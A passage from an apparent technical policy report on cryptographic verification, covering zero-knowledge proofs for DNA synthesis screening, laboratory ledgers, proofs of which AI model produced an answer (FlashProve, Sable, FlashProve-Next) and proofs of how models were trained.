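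The provider would keep a log of its orders and publish the log's Merkle root at the end of each month. The keeper of the hazard list would publish a root for each version of the transformed list. The provider could then prove this statement:

*Every order in the log with this root was screened against this version of the hazard list, and no order with a match was released without approval.*

The witness consists of the orders, their transformed windows, and any approvals. SecureDNA already has a form of approval. A biosafety officer can issue a customer with a signed exemption for certain sequences, and the customer uses it together with a one-time code from a security device. The public program would accept the witness only if every entry in the log passed these checks:

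- The entry lists every 30-base window of the order, and the keyservers transformed each one with the right key.
- The entry correctly records whether each transformed window is on the hazard list.
- If any window is on the list, the entry either records that the provider refused the order or contains a valid exemption for that match.

A provider can prove that a value is absent from the list if the list's keeper sorts the transformed hazards before building the Merkle tree. To prove that 13 is absent, for example, the provider can show that 9 and 16 are next to each other on the list, since 13 would have to be between them. Someone without the key learns nothing about the hazards from seeing those two values.

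This would make the proof large. If the list had about a billion entries, each path through the tree would contain 30 hashes, so two paths for each of 2,971 windows would add up to 178,260 hashes for one order. The program could instead check one signed receipt per order, which would take less computation, but the regulator would then have to trust the database server's answers.

The regulator would learn that the statement is true and roughly how many orders the log contains. The provider could hide that number by adding blank entries. Customers would still have to trust whoever writes the list. A dishonest list writer could add a company's secret gene to find out who else was ordering it, and no proof by the provider would expose this.

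### Unlogged orders, undeclared machines and unlisted hazards

The statement covers only orders in the log, and a provider that wanted to make something illegal would leave the order out. SecureDNA's servers already count how many sequences each provider submits, to enforce the daily limits, so a regulator could compare those totals with the log. This would reveal an order that the provider screened but did not log, but it would miss one that the provider neither screened nor logged.

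A regulator could look for orders missing from a provider's log by buying DNA under other names and later asking the provider to open the log entries for those purchases. If the provider left out 5% of its orders at random, the chance that all 60 of 60 test purchases would be in the log is about 5%. But a provider that hid only the orders of one trusted accomplice would pass every time. To catch that, the regulator would need evidence of how much the machines were used, such as readings from tamper-resistant counters or records of chemical purchases.

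An undeclared machine produces no log. Sherman and colleagues note that someone could avoid SecureDNA by buying a synthesis machine for less than $50,000 or using a provider that does not screen. Manufacturers could build screening and logging into new machines, but that would not affect machines already in use.

Even a provider that logged every order could prove only that it had searched for the sequences on its list. Naming the list's version in the proof makes this limit explicit, since a proof made in September does not cover a sequence added in October. If the provider also kept the old orders, it could screen them again and issue a new proof. SecureDNA extends its list beyond known sequences by including selected mutants, but a newly designed sequence with the same harmful function might not resemble any of them.

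### Who has to screen

Sherman and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that no law requires DNA providers to screen for hazards. Guidance from the US health department is not binding. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, voluntarily follow a common screening protocol.

Governments have moved towards firmer rules but have not settled them. A 2024 US framework required screening for DNA bought with federal research money. In May 2025, before all the framework's requirements had taken effect, a presidential order called for it to be revised or replaced. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

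A screening rule that covers only some countries or customers leaves an attacker free to order elsewhere. Complying is also harder for some than for others. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) examines how technical, economic and regulatory disparities reinforce one another, and recommends lowering barriers to entry in steps. It treats screening as one of several imperfect safeguards that work best when many adopt them. Requiring zero-knowledge proofs would add to the burden on small providers unless someone gave them the software, as SecureDNA does for screening.

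### Logs of how a sequence was designed

AI tools can now help biologists design sequences that do not occur in nature, so a provider may receive an order that resembles nothing on its list. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, proposes giving the provider evidence of how the sequence came about. Each design tool would record its work in a common format, and the record would accompany the sequence from tool to tool and on to the provider.

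Three established techniques would protect the record from later changes:

- **Hash chaining.** Each entry contains the hash of the one before, as in a warhead passport. Anyone who altered an early entry would have to recalculate all the later ones.
- **Hardware signing.** A chip signs the record with a key that does not leave it, which ties the record to a particular machine.
- **Append-only logs.** A shared public log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or replace old ones. A forger who recalculated a whole chain would be unable to change the hash already in the log.

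These methods make changes to a record detectable, but they are not zero-knowledge proofs. A provider or regulator who wants to know whether the design was harmless still has to read the record, which might describe a company's most valuable project. With a zero-knowledge proof, the designer could in principle show that every step in the committed record came from an approved tool and passed that tool's safety filter, without revealing the steps.

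A designer could also do the real work in an unlogged program and then enter the finished sequence into an approved one. The log would be accurate, but it would show only that someone imported a sequence. A provider could treat such a record as suspicious, but many honest researchers also start from a sequence they already have.

Berke and colleagues regard the technology as mature and see three main obstacles to using it: no institution exists to run the shared logs, keeping them would take more work for some researchers than for others, and regulators have few people to review the records. They recommend designing the institutions before spending more on the technology, while providers try out the logs voluntarily. Proofs might ease the shortage of reviewers, since a computer can check a proof in moments, but someone would still have to decide what the proofs should establish.

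### Ledgers for laboratories

Similar proposals exist for the daily work of laboratories. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, considers how distributed ledgers could help. These are records that several organisations keep together so that none of them can change past entries alone. A blockchain is the best-known type.

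A laboratory would add an entry to the ledger each time it transferred a sample, counted its stock or destroyed a culture. The entry would hold a hash of the full record, a time stamp and a few details, such as the quantity and a code for the person responsible. The full record would stay in the laboratory's own database. At the next inspection, the laboratory could open a record and show that it matches the hash. The time stamps would let inspectors, who visit only occasionally, check that staff had not written months of records just before the visit.

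Smith and colleagues describe tamper-evident records of this kind that do not use zero-knowledge proofs. They report that a few companies already sell related products. ServBlock, an Irish blockchain company, markets a system for exchanging laboratory data. But little public information is available about which laboratories use such systems, and no state has used one for its reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. Experience in other industries has been mixed. Maersk and IBM closed TradeLens, a blockchain platform for shipping, because too few companies joined.

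The ledger could also protect scientists with unpublished work. A scientist who puts a commitment to a new sequence on the ledger can open it after a rival publishes the same sequence, and so prove that she had it before the rival's publication.

But the details on the ledger can be sensitive, as Smith and colleagues note. A series of dates, quantities and staff codes could reveal when a company started a new project and how fast it is growing. Zero-knowledge methods could help here, because some commitments let others do sums with hidden numbers.

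Suppose a laboratory receives 5 vials, uses 3 and destroys 2. To commit to an amount *m*, it picks a random exponent *r* and publishes 2^*m* × 3^*r* modulo 23:

| Event | Amount | Random exponent | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Used | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Destroyed | 2 | 9 | 3 |

An inspector sees only the last column. Multiplying commitments adds the hidden amounts. Here 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves remainder 16 when divided by 23. This matches the commitment for the vials received, so the books balance. The laboratory chose random exponents that also balance, since 6 + 9 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11.

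The inspector also needs proof that each amount is small. Exponents here are counted modulo 11, so 8 vials used and 8 destroyed would also balance 5 received, because 16 and 5 leave the same remainder when divided by 11. The laboratory can prove this in zero knowledge by using bits, as in the circuit for 77. Real systems use much larger numbers, and they choose the two bases so that nobody knows which power of one gives the other. Anyone who knew that could commit to one amount and later claim another.

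Checking that recorded stocks balance would be more informative for plutonium than for bacteria, because a technician can grow a thousand doses from a drop of one vial without recording them. Automatic records from freezers, sequencing machines and door locks would make omissions harder, if inspectors could trust the equipment.

### Proofs between laboratories

Before sharing a sample, one laboratory might ask another to prove that it has a biosafety permit, or that its unpublished collection contains nothing from an agreed list. Small prototypes exist for parts of this, and at least one uses the term "zero-knowledge" more loosely than cryptographers do.

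*DNA Provenance Passport* presents what it calls a zero-knowledge framework for laboratory synthesis machines. A designer hashes and signs a sequence on their own computer, and the machine checks the signature against a registry of trusted people before making the DNA. This would hide the sequence from the machine's manufacturer and stop strangers from using the machine, but the hash and signature prove nothing about the sequence itself. A trusted designer could still sign a dangerous sequence. The framework deliberately checks where a sequence comes from instead of what it contains, so it would complement screening but could not replace it.

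Researchers often have to send similar documents to an AI company whose biology tools they want to use, to a DNA provider, and to the owner of a synthesis machine. *Know Your Researcher Bio*, a hackathon entry, proposes a portable credential that all three could check, each by its own rules, while seeing as little of the researcher's file as possible. Such digital credentials can use zero-knowledge proofs, for example to show that a permit is valid without revealing its number, but simpler methods can also hide individual fields. The entry says that, to its authors' knowledge, no public work has yet demonstrated such a system across all three settings.

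A proof about the contents of a collection would need more preparation. The laboratories would have to agree on the list, how similar two sequences must be to count as a match, and the program that compares them. To check that the committed sequences match what is in the freezer, an auditor could use a trusted machine to sequence randomly chosen tubes, including any the laboratory has not labelled.

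## Proving which AI model produced an answer

An AI model is easier to tie to a proof than a physical object, such as a tube in a freezer, because its weights are numbers and running it is a calculation. A proof can therefore cover every step from the committed weights to the answer.

Customers who use a model over the internet cannot tell from the text they receive which model wrote it. The provider could save money by using a smaller model or a less precise copy of the right one, or by cutting answers short. An attacker who broke into a server could alter the answers. Outside evaluators also cannot tell whether the model they tested is the one the developer later sells.

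### The claim

A proof of inference covers a statement of this form:

*The prover knows weights that match this published commitment, and running them on this prompt gives this answer.*

The verifier sees the commitment, the prompt and the answer. The witness consists of the model's weights and every intermediate value in the calculation. The claim being proved must specify one exact public procedure for running the model, including every rounding step and the rule for choosing each word.

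A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It reads the text so far, gives every token in its vocabulary a score, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In greedy decoding, it always picks the token with the highest score. Many services instead draw at random among the high-scoring tokens, which makes answers more varied.

Proving an answer takes four steps:

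1. **Commitment.** The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, once for each model.
2. **Inference.** The provider runs the model and sends the answer as usual.
3. **Proof.** The prover runs the model over the prompt and the finished answer together, records every intermediate value, and makes a proof about the record.
4. **Check.** The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, without needing the weights.

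Because the answer already exists, the third step can compute the scores at every position in a single pass through the model, without repeating the slow writing process. The proof then shows that each token is the one that the scores and the decoding rule require.

### Why matrix products are cheap to prove

Most of the computation in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, and proving the result correct takes only a few million more.

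In a small example, table *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and table *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier randomly picks the multipliers 1 and 10 for the rows and 1 and 5 for the columns. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

- Adding the rows of *A* with the multipliers 1 and 10 gives (31, 42).
- Adding the columns of *B* with the multipliers 1 and 5 gives (35, 47).
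- Multiplying these two lists gives 31 × 35 + 42 × 47 = 3,059, which leaves remainder 29.
- Adding the entries of *C* with the same multipliers gives 19 + 5 × 22 + 10 × 43 + 50 × 50 = 3,059, which also leaves 29.

If the last entry of *C* were 51 instead of 50, the final line would give 79. With random multipliers from a large field, a wrong table almost never passes. One sum of two products therefore replaces the four entries of *C*. For the larger tables, one sum of 1,000 products replaces a million entries, and the sum-check protocol can prove that sum. The prover's main extra work is combining the entries of three tables, which takes about three million multiplications.

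### Why softmax is expensive

Between the matrix products, the model applies functions that are not made of additions and multiplications alone. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%.

A finite field has no such exponential function. The designers therefore publish a table of allowed inputs with their rounded outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. Suppose each pair is packed into one number, the table contains 3, 5 and 8, and the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3. It declares that it used these entries 2, 1 and 0 times, and the two sides compare the following sums at a random point *Z*:

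1/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 3) = 2/(*Z* − 3) + 1/(*Z* − 5) + 0/(*Z* − 8)

If the prover had used the false entry 4, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 4), and the two sides could agree at only a few values of *Z*, whatever counts the prover chose.

This test would miss a cheat who used the false entry exactly 101 times, because 101 copies of 1/(*Z* − 4) add up to zero modulo 101. The number of lookups in one test must therefore stay below the size of the field. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that works in a field of about two billion elements but needs about 108 billion lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens. The system divides the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 (about one billion) and tests each group separately.

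The shortcut that reduces the work of proving matrix products doesn't apply to lookups, because the prover has to commit to every value and look it up. Softmax also occurs in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with all the earlier ones. The main model in Solberg's tests has 64 layers, each of which makes these comparisons in 40 different ways, so 4,096 tokens require about 21 billion softmax lookups. A text four times as long requires 16 times as many. Most of the other lookups check that the prover rounded numbers correctly and kept them within their permitted range.

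In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured six provers and found that the largest of these costs depends on the proof system and the length of the text. They also explain that AI hardware helps less than one might expect because its fastest circuits multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use field elements of 31 to 256 bits.

### How the cost has fallen

Early systems proved the outputs of small image-recognition networks. In 2024, ZKML translated models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system, while zkLLM used sum-check for the matrix products and lookups for the other functions. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. zkGPT and DeepProve later proved the outputs of much smaller models on ordinary server processors.

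| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics card | 0.39 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | About 0.68 seconds |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 0.34 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics card | 0.023 seconds |
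| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 graphics card | 0.009 seconds |

These figures are not directly comparable because the systems prove different statements and Sable does not keep the weights secret. Xia and colleagues also had to infer that zkGPT's test used 32 tokens. Dividing the figures by the number of parameters used for each token gives a fairer comparison. Solberg puts zkLLM at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and FlashProve at 0.56, about 54 times less. Faster graphics cards account for part of the gain.

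A company called Attestable also claims high speeds, of 53 to 77 tokens per second on a single H100. It labels these benchmarks early "alpha" results and has not published its code, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that it had solved a problem people considered impossible.

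Even so, published systems show that the gap between proving and inference is narrowing. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, one of ZKML's developers, on how several groups have worked to reduce it over the past two years. It calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### FlashProve

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published FlashProve on 2 November 2026, and anyone can download the code. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs from hash-based commitments similar to those in STARKs.

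The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters and public weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts: it contains many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token, so the prover computes with only about 17 billion parameters per token. The prover loads the weights one layer at a time, so it can run on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, plus about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

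| | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Proving overhead per graphics card | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

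Proving is much faster than in earlier work on the same model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens.

FlashProve reached 110 tokens per second by proving 24 requests together, which took 223 seconds, so a customer might wait several minutes for a proof. Most of the tokens were in the text that the model read. Under the default rule, a proof checks only one generated token, the one that follows the text. A second rule checks every token in an answer, but less strictly. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the second rule made no measurable difference to the speed.

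The overhead also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's baseline is the time vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to read a prompt. Writing a token usually takes much more computing time than reading one, so the overhead would be smaller for a service that mostly writes long answers.

A provider could also prove only some of its answers. If customers chose one request in a thousand at random after receiving the answers, a proving overhead of 72 to 94 times would add only about 7% to 9% to the provider's total computing time. 300 of these proofs would have about a 95% chance of exposing a provider that used the wrong model for 1% of requests.

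### What FlashProve does not cover

FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, or several hundred words, while real conversations are often far longer. It works only with mixture-of-experts models and requires greedy decoding, so it cannot show that a provider sampled tokens fairly. Solberg points out that a provider could cut an answer short and still produce a valid proof for the shorter text.

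The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which includes the number and size of its layers, so a developer that considers its architecture a trade secret would have to reveal it. Someone who measured how long each proof takes might also learn something about the weights, and Anthropic did not include protection against this in the current version.

Anthropic's team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Someone with a lot at stake could check a proof with the slow verifier.

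Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. The prover has no formal guarantee. A bug in the prover could leak the model's weights but could not make a correct verifier accept a false claim, so the developer has more reason to worry about it than the customer does.

Anthropic's researchers call the project "intermediate progress", according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026). The code is a research prototype that nobody has promised to maintain. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use it in a service.

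### Why the real answer may differ from the proved one

The greatest obstacle to using such proofs may be the arithmetic. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds 4 + 4 first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

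Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues note that running the same inference twice often gives different results for a harmless reason. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its software and on how many other requests it is processing, which slightly changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. This usually has no effect on the answer, but it can reverse the order of two tokens with almost the same score. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so the rest of the answer may change completely.

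A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with an integer version, which uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. This version differs slightly from the 16-bit model that customers normally use. In two sets of test texts, the two models' first choices of token differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions.

Small differences add up over a whole answer. If the two versions had an independent 6.8% chance of disagreeing at each position, they would agree throughout a 100-token answer only about 0.1% of the time. In Anthropic's test, none of 192 answers written with floating-point arithmetic matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

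An honest provider that answered with ordinary floating-point arithmetic would therefore often fail the strict check. A looser check would accept more honest answers but might also accept some from a different model. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that whether a provider can produce a proof depends on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sends enough prompts could learn about those values from the failures.

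Sable gets around this problem by having the provider answer customers with the integer model itself. FlashProve-Next instead uses a proof that allows for the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic. The preprints describing these systems have not been peer reviewed.

### Sable: serving the integer model

Tomer Solberg developed Sable at MoonMath.ai. Its integer model specifies every step exactly, and a purpose-built program runs that model to answer customers, so the proof covers the same calculation that produced the answer.

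Sable can also handle random choices. The customer sends a random number with the prompt, and both sides derive all the random draws from it by hashing. The provider therefore cannot choose draws that favour a particular answer. The proof also covers the rule for when to stop, so the provider cannot present part of an answer as the whole.

Solberg reports that one graphics card proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices and takes about 50 times as long as Sable's own program needs to process the same text. Proving 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. When serving one customer at a time, the integer model generates text slightly faster than a common 8-bit floating-point version. With 32 simultaneous requests, it runs at 79% of that version's speed.

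The integer model is less accurate than the ordinary 16-bit model, and its first choice of token differs at 13.7% of positions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the integer model scored 81.8% and the ordinary model scored 83.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 88.0% and 88.6%. Solberg traced about a third of the decline in text prediction to the coarse rounding of two sets of numbers used in attention. Finer rounding would make a proof take an estimated 30% to 68% longer.

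Sable also gives up zero knowledge. To prove that it used the committed weights, the prover divides them into columns and adds redundancy to each, which doubles its length. Any half of the lengthened column is enough to reconstruct the original. Each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen pieces of about 4.2 million in a column. After *T* proofs, a customer who kept them all would expect to have this share of the pieces:

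1 − *e*^(−153*T*/4,194,304)

The share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, and the customer could then calculate all the weights. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. Its proofs for the three models tested are also large, at 106 to 477 megabytes (of 2^20 bytes each), and take 19 to 56 seconds to check. Solberg plans to compress the proofs and add zero knowledge. So far, only the first component for the compression exists, a circuit for the verifier's hash function.

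FlashProve avoids the leak by hiding the weights in its commitment. That protection lasts for a limited number of proofs, so the provider has to prepare the model again after about 16 million requests.

### FlashProve-Next: sampling the real calculation

FlashProve-Next, a proposal by independent researcher Liang Song, leaves the provider's floating-point software unchanged. Additional software records the numbers passing between the model's parts while it answers. The prover then commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment selects random parts of the calculation to check.

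For each selected part, the proof calculates the output from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output matches it within a permitted rounding error. Every check starts from the recorded inputs, so small errors cannot build up from one layer to the next. The design is also meant to hide the model's architecture, secret instructions the provider adds to prompts, and any reasoning the customer does not see.

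Sampling makes the guarantee weaker. With the default settings, a provider can get just under half of the calculation or half of the tokens wrong in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch the most likely forms of cheating, such as answering with a cheaper model throughout. Stricter settings require more samples:

| Share of wrong work that the proof is designed to catch | Samples needed |
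|---|---|
| 50% | 315 |
| 30% | 615 |
| 20% | 981 |
| 10% | 2,073 |

The proof needs many samples because the prover works alone and can retry. At the 50% setting, it takes 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of one group is wrong, the 105 samples from that group all miss the errors with probability 2^−105. Song assumes a cheating prover can make 2^64 attempts, which raises the chance of success to about 2^−41.

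The design does not cover some kinds of cheating. For example, a provider can save computation by ignoring earlier tokens that have little influence on the next one, and the effect may be no larger than an ordinary rounding error. In Song's tests, if the proof checked only the outputs, this could save 12–15% of the computation for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. Checking one more recorded value reduced these savings to 6–8% and 19–37%, respectively.

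The prototype is also much less developed than the design. Its newest prover took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, using 153 samples and a weaker security setting. Song says this version still lacks a proof of zero knowledge. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model used public weights, so it did not show that the method can protect a secret model of that size.

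| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation proved | Integer version of the model | Integer version of the model | Random parts of the floating-point calculation |
| Random choice of tokens | Not covered | Covered | Covered, within the error threshold |
| Secret weights | Protected | Exposed after about 19,000 proofs | Protected in the design, but the proof is incomplete |
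| Largest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Not comparable, since it checks samples |

### Whether the model is the right one

These systems prove that the committed model gave an answer, but not that the answer is true or that the model is good. A poor or dangerous model can have a valid commitment, and proofs about its answers will pass.

A commitment also does not show that the weights belong to the model the provider names. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, calculate Sable's commitment and compare it with the provider's. If they are secret, the developer could commit to a cheaper model from the start and sell it under the name of its best one. Solberg therefore insists that customers never take the commitment from the server answering them. A public register would at least stop a provider from showing different commitments to different customers.

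To link a service to a safety assessment, the evaluator has to record the commitment and demand proofs during the test. Otherwise the developer could answer the test questions with one model and publish the commitment of another. Customers can check that their answers match the commitment in the evaluator's report. Any later change to the weights requires a new commitment, and the old assessment doesn't cover the changed model. A provider that prepares the same weights again, as FlashProve eventually requires, would also need to show that both commitments contain the same model.

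Providers often add their own instructions before the customer's question, and these can change the model's behaviour as much as a different set of weights. With Sable, the customer has to see these instructions to check the proof. FlashProve-Next would instead commit to them and keep them hidden. The provider could not change them without being detected, but the customer would not know whether they are acceptable.

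Anthropic suggests that people could also use proofs to convince others. For example, a software developer could show that an advanced model had reviewed its code, or a company could show that a model had approved its business plan. But the company could ask the question in fifty different ways and publish only the favourable answer. The proof would be genuine, but investors would have no way of knowing about the other forty-nine answers, so they would do better to choose the question themselves.

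## Proving how an AI model was trained

A proof of inference starts from a finished set of weights, so it cannot show where they came from. A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained a model on its books, and a regulator may want to know how much computing the training took. For now, both have to rely on what the developer reports.

### Four different claims

A developer might want to prove any of four things about a model:

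- **Data.** The training used this committed collection of texts and nothing else.
- **Procedure.** The training followed this committed program.
- **Computing.** The training took no more than this number of operations.
- **Result.** The finished model reaches this score on a test.

Only the claims about data, procedure and computing are about how the model was trained. Whether a claim about its score is true depends on the weights, not on how the developer obtained them.

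In each training step, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, and works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to it. These contributions are called gradients, and the backward calculation is called backpropagation.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 3. For the input 2, it gives 6, but the right answer is 10, so the error is −4. With the usual measure of error, half its square, the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8. If the training program subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weight, the new weight is 3.8. To prove this step, the prover has to show that the output 6, the gradient −8 and the new weight 3.8 were all computed correctly. The next step starts from 3.8, so a false value would affect every later weight.

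### The computing claim in numbers

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, according to a common rule of thumb. Running the model accounts for about two of these, a multiplication and an addition. Backpropagation accounts for about four, because it calculates gradients both for the weights and for the values that pass between layers.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

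6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A United States order, revoked in 2025, used a threshold of 10^26. A developer training a model of the same size would have to use fewer than about 4.1 trillion tokens to stay below the European threshold, and a dishonest developer might falsely claim to have done so.

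A maximum amount of computing is harder to prove than a minimum. A developer can prove the minimum by showing the computation it did, but to prove the maximum it must also show that it left no computation off the record. The parties also have to agree on what counts toward the total, such as failed runs and repeated calculations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even then, someone has to establish separately whether a limit on operations addresses the danger it is meant to address.

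### Why proving every step costs so much

FlashProve can use one commitment to a model's weights for millions of inference requests. During training, the weights change at every step, so the prover needs a new commitment for each one. The prover must also prove the backpropagation and the weight update, which inference does not involve. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. An 80-gigabyte card can handle it only by working on one layer at a time.

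Early proofs of training covered very small models. A 2023 system handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Policharla (2024), one of the system's developers, puts the proving overhead at about 4,000 times for a 4-gigabyte dataset.

*zkDL* (2023), by Sun and Zhang, extended such proofs to neural networks. Its prover records a series of training steps, then proves many layers and steps together. Training steps must run in order, but a prover with the complete record can work on all of them at once. In Kaizen (2024), each proof instead confirms the previous one, so the final proof stays small however long the run is. VeriLoRA (2026) proves a kind of training that needs fewer resources, in which the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to them.

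*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports the zkDL times below, Liang, Guo and colleagues report the Kaizen times in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), and Xia and colleagues report the VeriLoRA times. The systems prove different kinds of training, so the times are not directly comparable.

| System | Model | Proving time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 8-layer network, 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
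| Kaizen | VGG-11 image network, 10 million weights | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Small additions to language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Training all the weights of a leading model would be much harder to prove. Baker and colleagues estimate that such a proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, according to a later paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. At that rate, a proof for a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion.

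The 2025 estimate may now be too high, because FlashProve has since brought the overhead for inference below 100. But even if proving training had the same overhead as FlashProve's proofs of inference, which is 72, the proof would cost $7.2 billion.

Most of these proofs also reveal the training procedure, because the public program that checks them has to contain it. Developers often treat the procedure as a trade secret.

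A method that needs less computation is to have a trusted auditor repeat the training and compare the results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). For the logistic regression task from the 2023 system, training and auditing together took 7 seconds. But the auditor sees the data and has to redo the training, and the team had to make both runs round numbers the same way.

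### A design that checks samples of the run

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose proving only randomly chosen parts of a training run, without showing the auditor the data, the weights or the model's architecture. Their preprint covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, but only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

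The design has six stages:

1. **Make the run repeatable.** The trainer configures its software so that it always adds numbers in the same order. Repeating a step then gives exactly the same result, down to the last bit.
2. **Commit before training.** The trainer publishes a single hash that covers the training data, the initial weights and a private specification of the model and the procedure. The specification includes the random seed that determines the order of the data.
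3. **Prove a first step.** The auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
4. **Record the run.** At every step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer and links them in a hash chain. Network taps separately record hashes of the traffic between servers.
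5. **Freeze the record and draw the samples.** The auditor committed to a random number before the run. Once the auditor has signed the end of the chain, it reveals this number, which determines the steps, layers and values to check.
6. **Prove the samples.** The trainer repeats the chosen calculations on its own graphics cards and proves in a zkVM that they match the published record.

The trainer does not know the random number during the run, and the auditor cannot change it after seeing the record.

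### What the network taps add

Large training runs divide the model or the data among many servers, which exchange intermediate values and gradients. A tap on the cables between the servers gives the auditor a record that the trainer did not write. Without the taps, every commitment would come from the trainer, which could invent the record of a small, permitted run while its machines trained something else.

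Suppose a layer on one server calculates the value 0.75 and sends it to another. If the auditor asks about this value, the trainer proves that:

- the inputs and weights are in the committed record;
- they give 0.75 when the server multiplies and adds them in the specified order;
- 0.75 appears at the right place in the message that the tap recorded.

The auditor sees only that the proof is valid.

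The tap creates a problem like that of the neutron detector in a warhead inspection. The auditor has to trust the tap's record, but the tap has access to data that the trainer wants to hide. In the detailed security analysis, the tap hashes the traffic with a key hidden from the auditor, so the auditor cannot check guesses about the traffic against the hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the tap and that it does not collude with the trainer.

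Suitable taps also have not been built yet. They would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and the researchers want an open design that others can inspect. Until such taps exist, programmable network cards in the trainer's servers could sign a record of the traffic, but the auditor would have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

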